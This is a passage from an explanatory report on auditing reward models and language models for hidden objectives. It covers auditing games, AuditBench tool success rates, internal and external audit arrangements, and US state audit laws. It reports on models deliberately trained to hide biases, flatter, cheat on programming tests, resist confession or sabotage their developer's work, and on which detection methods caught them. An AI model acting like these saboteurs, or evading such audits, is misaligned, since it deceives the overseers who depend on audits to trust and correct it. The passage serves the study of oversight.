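### Which methods exposed it

Marks and colleagues found two ways around the model's defences that needed no access to its parameters. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. An auditor who took 20 samples would have a 21% chance of getting at least one revealing text with the first method and a 91% chance with the second.

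Both methods almost always failed on the replicated model. So did an AI questioner, even when the researchers told it which biases to ask about. Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 internal features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One of them was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or added a country's population in brackets. In the original Llama model, the same feature had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. Nobody tested whether a team of auditors would have recognised the feature's importance.

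People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers therefore gave the original game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning mattered most to the agents' success. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

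These results suggest that access to parameters and training data helps, but the game probably makes searching the data look more useful than it usually is. Its training data included documents that described the biases in plain words. Preference data contains only people's choices, so an auditor has to work out from thousands of pairs that, for example, annotators favoured lists.

### More access does not always help

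For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or cheating on programming tests. They gave an AI agent different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model, counting a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also dictate how its replies begin, with a helper model suggesting many openings | 51.6% |
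| Also have it write users' messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Also have it continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Also alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without the model's parameters but require more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Without the helper model, these tools were no better than chatting. The attempt to make the models more honest did harm because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

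Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. An outside evaluator may therefore gain more from a few extra permissions and good software than from access to the parameters alone. *AuditBench* did not include a search of the training data, so its results don't show how much that would have helped.

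All these experiments examined finished language models. A reward model is easier to audit in one respect, because it cannot refuse a question. But somebody still has to think of chocolate before testing whether the model is sensitive to it in recipes. Real faults may also be harder to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge gradually. A real reward model may have dozens of faults, so finding one is not enough.

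A developer could use the same kind of game to test the people who validate its reward models. One group would secretly alter 2% of the preference pairs so that answers with some odd feature always won, then train a reward model on the result. If the validators could not find the feature in a week, the developer would have less reason to trust their approval of other reward models.

### What each kind of access makes possible

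In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying a system and mostly rely on the company's account of how it was trained. At the second, they also see samples of training logs and part of the training data, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. The third adds full access to parameters and training data over several years, and the fourth is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 the researchers considered only the first level achievable immediately, and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year.

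A validator of a reward model needs a more specific list.

| What the validator gets | What it can then check |
|---|---|
| Scores for any answers it submits | Sensitivity to proxy features, and whether explanations of score differences hold up |
| The policy that the developer will train | Which answers score highest after best-of-n sampling or a trial run |
| The preference data and the annotators' instructions | Whether a bias came from the annotators, and whether labels are wrong |
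| The reward model's parameters | Internal features and influences that no edited answer has revealed |
| The weights of all reward signals, and the training logs | Whether the developer uses the audited version, and how much it counts |

The preference data is probably more useful to a validator than the parameters. A validator can measure a reward model's preference for jargon from scores alone, but the remedy depends on where that preference came from. If annotators strongly preferred jargon, the developer needs different annotators or instructions. If they preferred it only slightly and training exaggerated this, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found, the developer needs to change the training.

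The last row guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a correct finding about one component that misleads people about the whole. A validator could approve a reward model a week before the developer added a new signal from users' ratings. The approval would still be accurate, but people could infer little from it about the reward the policy was learning from.

### A separate team inside the company

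An internal audit team can see confidential data without the data leaving the company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports directly to the board. The company can staff it with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine outside specialists with an in-house head. They expect audits of models to go out of date faster than audits of a company's other controls, citing an interval of about 110 days between major model releases. Since a developer may retrain a reward model several times within one project, probably only an internal team could test every version.

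There is some evidence that internal auditors can find serious faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations the agent had marked as most worrying. The test was easy because the models made no attempt to hide their sabotage.

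Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. JPMorgan's model review group was separate from the traders and still approved the faulty model. An internal audit team would also need the power to stop a training run, since that kind of authority is part of what bank regulators meant by "effective challenge".

### An outside evaluator or a public benchmark

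Outside evaluators are more independent but scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of leading AI systems at specialised organisations. They estimate that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level they define and $1 million or more at the next. Those figures are for auditing a company, so auditing one reward model should cost less.

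An auditor has a conflict of interest if the company it audits chooses and pays it. A fee that does not depend on the result, like the one Upstart's monitor received, solves only part of the problem, because the auditor may still hope for more work or for access to the next model. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues favour moving away from direct payment but found too little evidence to recommend a particular replacement.

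Trade secrets are a more manageable obstacle. Companies already let outsiders examine confidential material before a merger, often in isolated rooms or on monitored computers. A developer could give the validator a connection that returns scores without revealing the reward model's parameters. The developer should not be able to see which answers the validator submits, because it could train on them. Software that protects both sides' secrets exists, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

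Preference data is more sensitive because it may include users' private conversations. The validator could read a random sample on the developer's premises and take away only its conclusions. The validator has to draw the sample itself, since the developer could otherwise pick the cleanest data.

Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, although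 talking to METR was his job. A written agreement made before the audit could list what the evaluator may see and which employees may answer its questions.

A public benchmark such as RewardBench 2 avoids most of these difficulties. It is cheap to run, applies the same test to every reward model and needs only scores. But a private reward model appears on it only if the developer submits the results, and a developer can train on its public questions. A benchmark also doesn't cover the preference data or the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that some high-scoring reward models failed to improve a policy from a different lineage.

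The most practical arrangement is probably for an internal team to test every version and an outside evaluator to repeat a sample of those tests with its own questions, which the developer has never seen. A benchmark would help compare candidates early on.

### State laws on audits

None of the three main US state laws on AI developers' safety practices requires audits yet. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Only the Illinois law will require independent annual audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law also sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and for publishing the audit report.

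The Illinois auditor must check whether the developer complied with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer's main duty under the act is to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework covers catastrophic risks, the measures against them, cybersecurity, governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that large developers must normally report to the state every three months on their assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use.

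These duties probably apply to a reward model only indirectly. If a developer's framework promised an independent test of each reward model before training, the Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had kept that promise. Without such a promise, the duties would probably not cover a reward model that favoured flattery, because it would be unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues also list emotional dependence on AI among the risks auditors should examine, and they read neither the California nor the New York law as covering it.
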